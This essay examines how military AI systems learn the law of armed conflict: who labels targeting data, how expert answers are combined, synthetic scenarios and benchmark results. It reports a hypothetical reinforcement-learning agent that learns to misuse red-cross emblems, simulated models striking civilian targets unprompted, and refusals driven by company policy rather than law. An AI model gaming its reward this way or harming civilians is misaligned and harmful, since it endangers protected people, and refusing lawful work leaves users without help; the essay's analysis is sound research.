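In 2000 the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia thought it unlikely that "a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander" would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It concluded that the values should be those of the reasonable military commander. This commander is hypothetical, so the people who label an army's training data have to judge what he would have decided.

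### The candidates

Commanders have the most obvious claim, since the legal test refers to a reasonable commander. They know how much losing a bridge would weaken the enemy, which a civilian lawyer mostly has to take on trust, and how long a drone can watch a house before another unit needs the drone. But a real commander may fall short of the legal standard. He answers to his superiors for the mission and feels responsible for his soldiers' lives, while the families in the flats next to the target cannot hold him to account.

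Military lawyers know the treaties and have usually seen operations. Article 82 of Protocol I already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, so an army would not have to create a new profession. However, advising a commander is often different from labelling an example. An adviser may say that an attack is defensible because a respectable argument supports it, even if she would reject that argument as a judge. The instructions to annotators should therefore ask for their own best view of the law. Military lawyers also work for a government that can replace them, so labels that come only from serving lawyers may change when the senior lawyers are replaced. In February 2025, for example, Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the US Army and Air Force.

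Judges are independent of the army and practised at separating what the law says from what they would prefer. They have ruled on few attacks, but an army could ask retired judges to label new files. The argument against using judges is that they lack military experience. For example, the 200-metre standard in Gotovina was a mistake that any artillery officer could have pointed out. Criminal judges would also have to stop giving the accused the benefit of the doubt when labelling files.

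The ICRC has no stake in who wins a war, visits detainees on all sides, and publishes detailed interpretations of the law. But those interpretations don't bind states, and the ICRC doesn't have to fight under the rules it proposes. It might also decline to label one army's target files, because its delegates depend on the trust of every party to a conflict and could lose the trust of that army's enemy.

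Officers and lawyers from allied states could spot national habits that an army no longer notices in itself. But an ally that relies on the larger partner for its security may be reluctant to object, and may not think it has a duty to. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions requires states to respect the Conventions and "ensure respect" for them. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) explains that the International Court of Justice reads this as a duty to act against violations by other states too. Britain rejects that reading and accepts a duty only for people and companies within its own jurisdiction.

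Armies rarely ask for the judgement of civilians who live under attack, although those civilians bear the harm. The political scientist Janina Dill interviewed 87 Afghans who had suffered coalition attacks, and published the results in 2019 as *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*. Interviewees who thought that the harm was unintended and the attack necessary tended to blame the attackers less, and some did not blame them at all. This answers the objection that victims would call every attack unlawful. But 87 people can't represent a country, and they described the attacks from their own experience, without access to the attacker's intelligence. Their views on blame also don't show how many deaths they would accept for a given target.

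Civilians can contribute more on facts. People from a bombed town know that several families move into one house when the shelling starts, and which market stays open at night. An army could learn this from refugees, since anyone still living under enemy control would risk their life by helping. It should also consider the civilians on its own side, who have an interest in the decision too. If it spares a rocket launcher because eight people live next door, the next rocket may kill people on its own side.

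The last candidate is the company that builds the model. Its engineers know best where the model fails, and the makers of a general language model must decide anyway which requests it should refuse. But a company is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, and it sells to customers who read the law differently. Sari and Evans add that most British AI companies are small and that many employ no lawyers, let alone any who know the law of armed conflict.

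An army can use several of these groups for different questions. Commanders can estimate the military advantage, people who know the town can correct assumptions about who will be in the building, and lawyers and former judges can give the legal conclusion. This division of labour reduces mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but it does not settle how many deaths are too many.

### When the disagreement is about the law itself

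Experts who agree on the facts sometimes give different answers only because their governments read the treaty differently, not because they weigh lives differently. Four of these disputes over interpretation would affect many labels.

The first disagreement is over objects that sustain a war. Article 52 of Protocol I allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to "military action". The United States includes objects that support the enemy's ability to keep fighting, such as oil sold to pay for weapons. Its lawyers point to the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed Confederate cotton for the same reason. In 2015 and 2016, American aircraft bombed tanker trucks that carried Islamic State's oil and buildings where the group kept its cash. The ICRC considers the link between such objects and military action too remote, as did most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual,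 a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. They worry that almost any business that pays taxes could be said to sustain a war. Both sides would allow an attack on a depot that fuels the enemy's tanks, and disagree only about objects that contribute money to the war.

Experts and states also disagree about who counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy what the law protects. It must cause this harm directly, normally in a single step. And the person must be acting in support of one side against the other. Under the same guidance, members of an armed group can be attacked at any time only if their continuous function is to fight. The United States treats everyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group as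 a lawful target. The ICRC's reading therefore protects a group's full-time cook, but the American one does not. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal service, objected that the ICRC's reading favours irregular fighters, because a uniformed army cook can be attacked at any time.

The ICRC consulted several dozen experts on this guidance for years. They disagreed so much that the ICRC published the text as its own view, without their names. A developer who trains on the guidance would be using the opinion of one respected organisation, and should record it that way.

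States also differ over how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. Under the American manual, which rejected the presumption of civilian status until July 2023, commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain and France accepted the presumption when they joined Protocol I, but both declared that it applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

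Even governments that accept the presumption have not said what level of certainty removes it. Sari and Evans argue that the level depends on the circumstances, so a headquarters that attacks at a time of its own choosing should be more certain than an ambushed patrol returning fire. They also note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

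The fourth dispute is about how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger to limit civilian casualties. The NATO committee listed this as an open question. When Australia and New Zealand joined Protocol I, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state should put its soldiers' safety before that of civilians outside its control. In 2009 the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers must accept risks to spare the other side's civilians, as they would for their own. Suppose a military staff expects 12 civilians to die if it bombs a house, and two civilians and three soldiers to die if it sends in infantry instead. Kasher and Yadlin's argument points towards bombing, and Margalit and Walzer's towards sending in infantry.

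A vote would hide disputes over how to read the law. If six American lawyers and four ICRC delegates vote on whether an oil field is a military objective, the result will probably be six to four, and will reflect only who was invited. The state would do better to choose a reading first and then ask the experts to apply it even if they disagree, as lawyers routinely do with statutes they dislike. The files should also keep labels for the main rival readings, so that the oil field is recorded as a military objective on the American reading and a civilian object on the ICRC's. If a government changes its reading, as the Pentagon did in 2023 on presuming civilian status in cases of doubt, its developers can then retrain the system without asking anyone to review the files again. An ally with a different reading could use the same data.

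### Combining ten answers

Experts who apply the same reading of the law will still differ over how much civilian harm is excessive. Suppose ten of them read the same file, and each states the highest number of expected civilian deaths that the target would justify. In this invented example, their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The staff expect the attack to kill eight civilians.

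| Rule for combining the answers | Resulting limit | Attack expected to kill 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.6 | Permitted |
| Average without the highest and lowest answers | 5.75 | Forbidden |
| Median | 4 | Forbidden |
| Majority, at least six of ten | 3 | Forbidden |
| Eight of ten must approve | 1 | Forbidden |
| Most protective answer | 0 | Forbidden |

Only the plain average permits the attack, which seven of the ten experts would forbid. It does so because one expert answered 50. Without that answer the average would be 5.1, and if that expert had answered 1,000 it would be 104.6. This is a realistic danger, since Statman's officers gave a few answers of that kind. An expert who wants a lenient system can also raise the average by exaggerating. The experts who said 10, 20 and 50 can't raise the median by giving larger numbers.

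A majority vote gives nearly the same result as using the median limit, because experts approve an attack by majority only if most of their limits are at least as high as the expected toll. With an odd number of experts, the two rules always agree.

The most protective reading has some appeal when a mistake kills people, and it guarantees that no expert considers an approved attack excessive. But it gives each expert a veto. Here it would forbid any attack on this target that was expected to kill even one civilian, which is stricter than Protocol I. It also becomes stricter as the panel grows, because among 100 experts somebody will nearly always answer zero. Requiring eight approvals out of ten would ignore one or two unusual answers but still demand broad agreement. No treaty specifies how broad the agreement should be, so an army that chose eight would have to justify the number.

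Developers may choose one of these rules without noticing. Suppose the model has to learn a single limit *m* from the ten answers. If training minimises the sum of the squared differences between *m* and each answer, *m* becomes the average, because that sum is smallest when the differences above and below *m* cancel out. If training minimises the sum of the plain distances instead, *m* becomes the median, because moving *m* towards the side with more answers reduces the total. Both formulas are standard, and a programmer might pick the first from habit. With yes-or-no labels, three of the ten experts say yes to this attack, so the model's score will approach 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 then turns the score into a majority vote.

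The choice of panel can matter more than the choice of rule. If the army replaces the three strictest experts, who answered 0, 0 and 1, with three who would answer 20, the median rises from 4 to 15 and the attack goes ahead.

Some developers would rather weight the experts by reliability. A statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each annotator's error rate from how well their answers agree with everyone else's. It works well on factual questions, such as whether an image shows a tank. On an evaluative question, it would treat a human rights lawyer who disagreed with nine officers as error-prone and give her answers less weight.

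Separate labels for distinction, precautions and proportionality create a further problem. In this example, three lawyers assess one attack, which is lawful only if it passes all three tests:

| | Military objective? | Adequate precautions? | Harm not excessive? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
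| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The attack passes each test by two votes to one, so a program that combines the majority answers will label it lawful, although all three lawyers think it is unlawful. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Separate labels for each test are still useful, but the developer should also keep each lawyer's overall conclusion and send the case back for discussion when those conclusions conflict with the program's result.

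### Showing the disagreement to the user

A developer could also show the answers to the person who decides, without combining them. In the example, the screen might show that three of ten experts would accept eight expected deaths, that the ten experts' limits ranged from 0 to 50, and that the middle half of those limits lay between 1 and 10.

Sari and Evans analyse a fictional case that supports this approach. An AI system invented by a British defence laboratory recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements, without showing the commander how uncertain the data are, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans conclude that a commander who relied on such a system without understanding its reasons would have broken the law. For proportionality, they say, he would at least have to understand, review and accept the system's exact factual and legal reasoning,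 unless he could place absolute confidence in it. The spread of answers, with the experts' reasons, would give him something to review, whereas a display of only the word "proportionate" would not.

Telling a commander that three of ten experts consider an attack lawful would not always make him more careful. If he wants to attack, he could point to the three who agree with him. He might also mistake "three of ten" for a 30 per cent chance that the attack is lawful. On a day with hundreds of targets, nobody will have time to study ten opinions on each.

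A display that combines all causes of expert disagreement in one percentage would be of little use to a commander, because the right response depends on the cause. If half the experts suspected that the building was now a clinic, the staff should check the building. If the experts interpreted the law differently, the commander should follow his own state's interpretation and ignore the others. He should use his own judgement only if they disagreed about how much weight to give the expected harm.

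The army also needs a default for cases in which nobody looks closely. It could, for example, require staff to send the file to a senior commander and his lawyer for a decision when fewer than eight of the ten experts approve. The disagreement would then determine how much human attention an attack receives, but not whether it is lawful. There is no public evidence on how officers react to displays of expert disagreement, so an army should test them in exercises before relying on them.

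### Who has the authority to choose?

Somebody still has to choose the panel, the reading of the law and the rule for combining answers. Sari and Evans think this is the state's job. The treaties bind states, and when a company acts on a government's instructions or under its control, international law attributes the company's conduct to that government. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a United Nations resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. A government therefore can't treat training as a technical stage to which the law doesn't yet apply.

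Sari and Evans find that Britain has left much of this work undone. The Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and it instructs industry to obtain its own legal advice. They object that a company can't decide what Britain's obligations are. It can only design systems to meet them once the ministry has stated them in enough detail, for instance by specifying what confidence level a system must reach before it reports that no civilians are present. The ministry is revising its manual on the law of armed conflict to cover AI, but when they wrote, it had not yet published the section on legal governance in its handbook for AI developers.

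Delay is a problem because, once a company has spent years and a great deal of money on a system, the government has to pay for a redesign, give up the system or stretch its reading of the law to fit it. Sari and Evans expect more calls to stretch the law as the costs rise. Companies' promises offer limited protection. Palantir, which operates Maven, says its customers' legal obligations should "inform" what it builds, but Sari and Evans point out that this may be less than a promise to comply.

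In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that engineers build legal interpretations and value judgements into military software in peacetime, while the law mostly applies later. War crimes, for example, require a connection to an armed conflict, so prosecuting them is a poor way to address a careless design decision made years before one. Lubin wants international law to develop rules for "just preparation for war", either in a new treaty or by interpreting existing treaties more broadly.

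Lubin's main example is an invented drone fleet, Emberstrike. Its developers train it on past battles in open countryside, and an army then uses it in a crowded city. It mistakes people repairing rooftop antennas or clearing rubble for fighters, and raises so many alarms that the officers who are supposed to approve each strike stop checking them properly. Lubin admits that he exaggerated these flaws on purpose. They are also mainly errors of fact, which any state would want to correct. His argument applies better to a case like the oil field. If an American contractor labels every oil field that funds the enemy as a military objective, the system will work as intended, and a user in another country may never learn that his own government rejects that reading of the law. Lubin notes that the arms trade can carry false assumptions from one war to another, and it can carry legal interpretations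 in the same way.

A state has authority over its own labels, but its reading of the law can still be wrong. Other governments may protest, and a court may later disagree, as the Dutch civil court did about the bombing at Chora. A state is judging its own case when it decides what its forces may do. If it published its reading and its instructions to annotators, outsiders could object before the system is in use. It could do this without revealing the target files, although the enemy could learn something about where the limits lie.

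### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much say a company has over military use of its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. Talks collapsed in the winter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for non-military work.

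The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one designation was unlawful because the government had used it to punish the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic has noble intentions, but finding that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the two rulings can both stand because the majority found that the statute before it, unlike the one in California, requires no bad motive. The dissenting judge thought both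 statutes require one.

The majority's reasons bear directly on training. According to Steptoe, the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same is true of almost any company that trains and maintains a model, although few have disagreed openly with the Pentagon about its use.

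Each side has a reasonable concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a policy institute that opposed Judge Lin's decision, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that an operation depends on. An officer who loses a tool mid-battle can't wait for a contract negotiation. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that states its limits openly before a sale gives the customer a chance to buy elsewhere, though this argument is weaker if the limits are unclear or the customer already depends on the product.

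The courts did not decide who may interpret the law of armed conflict, and the two sides were not really arguing about it. Domestic surveillance of Americans is mostly a matter for American law. No rule of the law of armed conflict mentions AI, and Sari and Evans think people may let machines make legal determinations where no rule forbids it and the machines do so lawfully. On that view, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons is stricter than the law. Others hold that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and for them the ban partly restates the law.

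If a company trains a model to refuse attacks the company considers unlawful, a government that reads the law differently will think the model refuses lawful orders. They can reduce this conflict by specifying in the contract what the model will refuse, the interpretation of the law behind those refusals, and some test cases. The company could then decline the contract if it thought the interpretation was wrong. It may have to decline, because a government's approval does not always protect the company's staff. Sari and Evans note that under British law, people who supply an AI system may be criminally liable if they aid a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions.

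Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 4 December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

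Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms also rule out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, a much broader description than the two exclusions at the start of the dispute. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep using its other suppliers. One company's refusal therefore will not keep a particular reading of the law out of military software unless its competitors also refuse.

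## Can legal texts and invented scenarios take the place of records?

Real records are scarce or distorted, and experts disagree when they label new cases. A developer could instead train a system on legal texts or invented scenarios. Such data are cheap to produce, contain no secrets, and can cover situations that no army has recorded. But a treaty doesn't settle whether a particular building is a military objective, so somebody still has to make that judgement.

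### Training on treaties and manuals

A developer can fine-tune a language model on the Geneva Conventions, military manuals and legal commentaries. The model learns to predict the next word of the text, just as a model trained to copy an expert learns to predict the expert's decision. It will learn that "excessive" is often followed by "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That wording doesn't specify how many deaths are excessive, so the model can't learn the answer from it.

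The treaties themselves add little training data, because the four Geneva Conventions and Protocol I have just over 500 articles between them and a general language model has almost certainly seen them already. Manuals and commentaries add more, because they record how lawyers read the articles. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives the example of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 took this to prohibit assassination and putting a price on an enemy's head, which few people would guess from the word alone. A model trained on that manual learns its writers' interpretation, so the judgement comes from them and from the developer who chose that manual over another country's.

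Armed forces already buy fine-tuned models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts that include Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned for planning and analysing adversaries.

Anthropic developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025, *From Rogue to Safe AI*). An army could include the rules on attack and detention in the list. People would then choose the principles, but the model would decide whether each draft breached them, relying on what it had learned in earlier training about what counts as "excessive" civilian harm.

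### Scenarios with model answers

An invented scenario consists of a situation, a question about what the law requires, and a reference answer that serves as the label. Whoever writes the answer supplies the judgement. One lawyer may write both the scenario and the answer, but developers increasingly use language models to draft them. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models from three companies passages of American military doctrine and told them to turn each passage into a multiple-choice question. People then checked that the passage supported the marked answer. Johns and colleagues built the resulting 519 questions, in 12 categories, as a test, but also suggest using them to train small models that check the output of larger planning systems.

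One advantage of invented scenarios over records is that the author can change a single fact. If two detention files differ only in the man's tribe, the model answer should be the same for both. If the author adds to one file that the man buried a bomb on 3 May, the answers may differ. A few thousand such pairs would teach a system which facts matter legally. This is hard to learn from archives where tribe and conduct are correlated. Authors can also write examples of rejected targets to replace the records that armies threw away.

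Scenario writers can't invent the facts of a war, however. A writer who doesn't know how often families share a house during shelling will put the wrong number of people in the house, and legal skill won't correct the error. Forecasts of civilian harm still have to be based on data from real strikes.

### Practice for reward

In reinforcement learning, a program practises in a simulator and receives points for the results. Training makes actions that led to above-average scores more likely. Nobody labels individual decisions, so human judgement enters through the reward, which is the formula for awarding points, and through the simulator, whose designers decide how the enemy and the civilians behave. If the reward gives ten points for a destroyed bridge and subtracts two for each civilian death, its designer has valued a bridge at five civilian lives.

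Kwik and Wiese (2025) observe in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* that war gives both sides strong incentives to deceive. Their title raises the possibility that a system could learn on its own to misuse signs that the law protects, such as the red cross. An invented scenario involving a convoy shows how this might happen.

Suppose a program is trained in a simulator where ten trucks carry ammunition to the front, and it earns one point for each truck that arrives. The enemy destroys four out of ten ordinary trucks but never fires on vehicles with a red cross. An unmarked convoy earns six points and a marked one earns ten, so the program will learn to paint red crosses on the trucks, although Article 38 of Protocol I forbids improper use of the emblem. If the designer subtracts three points for misuse, the marked convoy still earns seven. A penalty of five reduces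 its score to five, less than the unmarked convoy earns, if the simulator always detects the misuse. If it detects only half of the cases, the expected penalty is 2.5 points, and the marked convoy earns more again, with an average of 7.5.

The simulator may also leave out the worst consequence. Real soldiers who found ammunition under a red cross might begin to fire on ambulances, and the wounded would suffer. A simulated enemy that follows fixed rules will keep sparing every marked vehicle, so the program never learns about this harm. The designer could remove painting the cross from the list of possible actions, but the program might then learn to protect its trucks by parking them beside a hospital.

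### Rules written directly into software

The alternative is to write the prohibitions into the software by hand. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) describes how this might work for a whole targeting process. The hypothetical system generates possible attacks, predicts the results of each, and removes those that fail a series of legal filters. It then ranks the rest by military advantage.

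Let *IH* stand for the expected incidental harm to civilians and *MA* for the expected military advantage. The proportionality filter lets an attack through if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

where *p* is the threshold above which harm is excessive. A second filter deals with the duty to minimise harm, and selects the plan with the lowest *IH* / *MA*. This is already an interpretation. Suppose one bomb offers an advantage of 10 at a cost of 10 expected deaths, and a smaller one offers 7 at a cost of 8. The ratios are 1 and 1.14, so the filter selects the larger bomb and accepts two more deaths. Kwik and colleagues defend this by noting that commanders need not choose a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage, but another lawyer might think 7 was enough.

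The third filter covers Article 57(3), on choosing between objectives. As printed, it selects target *x* if the two advantages are similar and *x* involves less harm, and otherwise selects target *y*. Suppose attacking *x* would bring an advantage of 10 and two expected deaths, while attacking *y* would bring an advantage of 3 and eight expected deaths. The advantages aren't similar, so the formula selects *y*, which is worse in both respects. This is surely a slip, and a careful reader can find and correct it in a few minutes. In a trained network, the same mistake would be spread over millions of weights, and a tester might never try the pair of targets that reveals it.

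Kwik and colleagues propose getting the numbers for these formulas from human annotators, who would score possible results for each value, such as military advantage or civilian life. A learned model would then predict those scores for new cases. They accept a less transparent method for this part because they regard assessments of harm and advantage as subjective, and the law sets no rigid standard for them. But this puts the most disputed judgement in the least transparent part of the system. If *p* is 1 and eight civilians are likely to die, the attack fails the test when the annotators' scores imply an advantage of 4 and passes when they imply 10. The screen would show a clear legal test in both cases. Using a single *p* also means assuming that if five deaths are acceptable for some advantage, 500 are acceptable for a hundred times as much, which no treaty states.

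Kwik and colleagues think telling military aircraft from civilian ones may soon be feasible, but telling fighters from civilians may remain very difficult. They don't claim that anyone could build the whole system. Written rules work best where the law is already specific. There, developers can use them alongside any of the trained systems, for example to rule out a weapon that a treaty bans.

### Does matching a pattern amount to following a rule?

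Schieman, who works at the US Military Academy, argues that three difficulties make following the law much harder than engineers assume, whether they write rules or train on data.

Laws vary in how specific they are and in whether they command or only permit. Their wording is also vague. Article 57(4) of Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and how strict the rule is depends on the word "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. Finally, rules have to be applied together. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry the emblem. In counter-insurgency wars, however, armies have often allowed their soldiers to fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier deciding what to do needs to know both rules, the reasons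 for them and the local situation.

Schieman argues that it matters whether a machine follows the law or merely complies with it, though he has some sympathy with the objection that commanders may care only about compliance. He draws on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that a person follows a rule only if he accepts it and his acceptance explains what he does. Schieman wears shoes while typing, so he complies with an imaginary rule that requires shoes at the keyboard, but he isn't following it. Likewise, a machine trained on lawful acts, with no representation of the law, would not learn that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn something that closely resembles this rule, and Schieman sees a vast moral difference between a prohibition and a tendency that holds when other things are equal.

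The reason a system spares a house hardly matters to the woman inside, but it matters to the developer, who has to predict whether the system will spare the next one. Schieman's argument is most persuasive in this practical form. Trained systems perform badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, so a record of compliance in one war is weak evidence about another.

His example is a machine that can't represent the law at all. A language model can recite Article 48 on request, so the question is whether it follows the rule when it acts. Four tests bear on this question, but all of them used general models that had learned the law mostly from ordinary training text, and none compared a model before and after fine-tuning on legal texts.

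### Knowing the rule

The 519 questions by Johns and colleagues test knowledge. Each has three options, so a model that guessed would score about 33 per cent. Johns and colleagues report testing 21 models, although their table lists 20. Scores range from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. No model refused more than nine questions.

One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage, and asks for the main legal constraint. The correct option restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The other two options are that any civilian death is forbidden and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model that has read the manual will choose correctly, but the question leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

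Other questions have little to do with attack or detention. In one, an official asks whether a general's financial disclosure form has been reviewed, and the correct answer is that the official is owed a prompt reply. Another concerns proportionality in self-defence, which is a different rule from proportionality in civilian harm. American rules on self-defence let soldiers use more force than the attacker did if the situation requires it. A single average over all these questions is therefore a rough measure of knowledge of the law of armed conflict. Even strong models tended to do worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning than on clear rules of engagement.

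### Refusing a flagrant order

Mavi and colleagues tested whether language models refuse unlawful requests. They wrote 322 requests that plainly violate the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law, such as questions about how to disguise fighters as civilians or terrorise a population into submission. They sent each request once to each of eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, and had three language models vote on whether the reply was a refusal.

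Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request. GPT-4o refused 98.8 per cent, and Mistral Large, the least strict, refused 88.8 per cent and answered the other 36. The models differed more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a reason in only 8 per cent of cases, against 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Mavi and colleagues added standing instructions that listed what the law forbids and requires, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of explanation rose from 25 to 98 per cent. This is encouraging, because such instructions take almost no effort to add. But the researchers also found that more complex requests, in technical language or for computer code, still exposed weaknesses.

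These requests are openly unlawful. An officer who is about to bomb a clinic by mistake thinks it is a barracks, so he asks for a plan to attack a barracks and attaches an old photograph. A model that only recognises criminal intentions has no reason to refuse him. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing anything that sounds military, so the rate needs to be read together with how the model treats lawful requests.

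### Drafting a plan

A third test is closer to staff work. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a plan as the commander of one side. The scenarios contain legal problems such as human shields or a military objective next to a protected building. Three military lawyers turned the relevant rules into checklists, and three language models used them to mark the plans.

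| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best score would be poor for a legal adviser. If a plan raises five legal constraints and a model has an independent 92 per cent chance of complying with each, it will comply with all five only 66 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Li and colleagues found that most errors occurred because a model failed to identify a constraint, and that models seldom identified one and then disregarded it. Asking five of the models to reason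 in writing before answering raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, which an army might want to do where it has no reliable connection. Engineers often compress a model to save memory, by storing its weights with fewer digits. In the most compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. An army's test results for a full model may therefore not hold for the compressed version it deploys.

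The refusals followed no legal principle. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused all the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues judged the violence comparable. The most likely explanation is company policy on sensitive subjects.

The differences between the leading models are less certain than the table suggests, because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, helped to mark their own plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models that used the checklists agreed with human experts in 89 per cent of cases on average. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71 per cent. The lower figure may be the most useful in the study, because it measures how often recent models reach the experts' legal conclusion by themselves.

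### Acting over many turns

Drinkall's experiment tests conduct over a longer period. Copies of the same model control six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a country chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu includes five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets (such as a bridge or a power station) and five on civilian targets (such as a hospital or a refugee camp). Another copy of the model summarises the events for the next turn. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models.

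| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run has room for 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so random choice would produce 42 civilian strikes. Even Llama 3.1 chose fewer than a tenth of that number. The models had evidently learned a tendency to avoid civilian targets, but it sometimes failed, as Schieman feared. The strikes also came in clusters. In runs where a model attacked civilians, it did so about five times on average. One possible reason is retaliation, since every country reads about the others' attacks, but Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians.

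Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike an expected death toll, based on three past attacks of that type. The average expected toll of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful only for comparison, because real tolls depend on the time of day, warnings and many other factors. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so counting them only measures how often a plan would need a proportionality assessment.

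GPT-4o took part in three of the four tests. It answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly and refused nearly 99 per cent of the flagrantly unlawful requests, yet it attacked civilians in about a third of its simulated wars without being asked to. Part of the contrast comes from the number of opportunities, since a small rate per decision adds up to a serious one over a campaign. Its 1.5 civilian strikes per run are 0.6 per cent of the possible actions, lower than the 1.2 per cent of unlawful requests that it answered.

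The experiment has clear limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. The models also acted as whole governments, with no legal adviser and no uncertainty about what the targets were. The only statistically reliable difference in civilian strikes per run is between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5.

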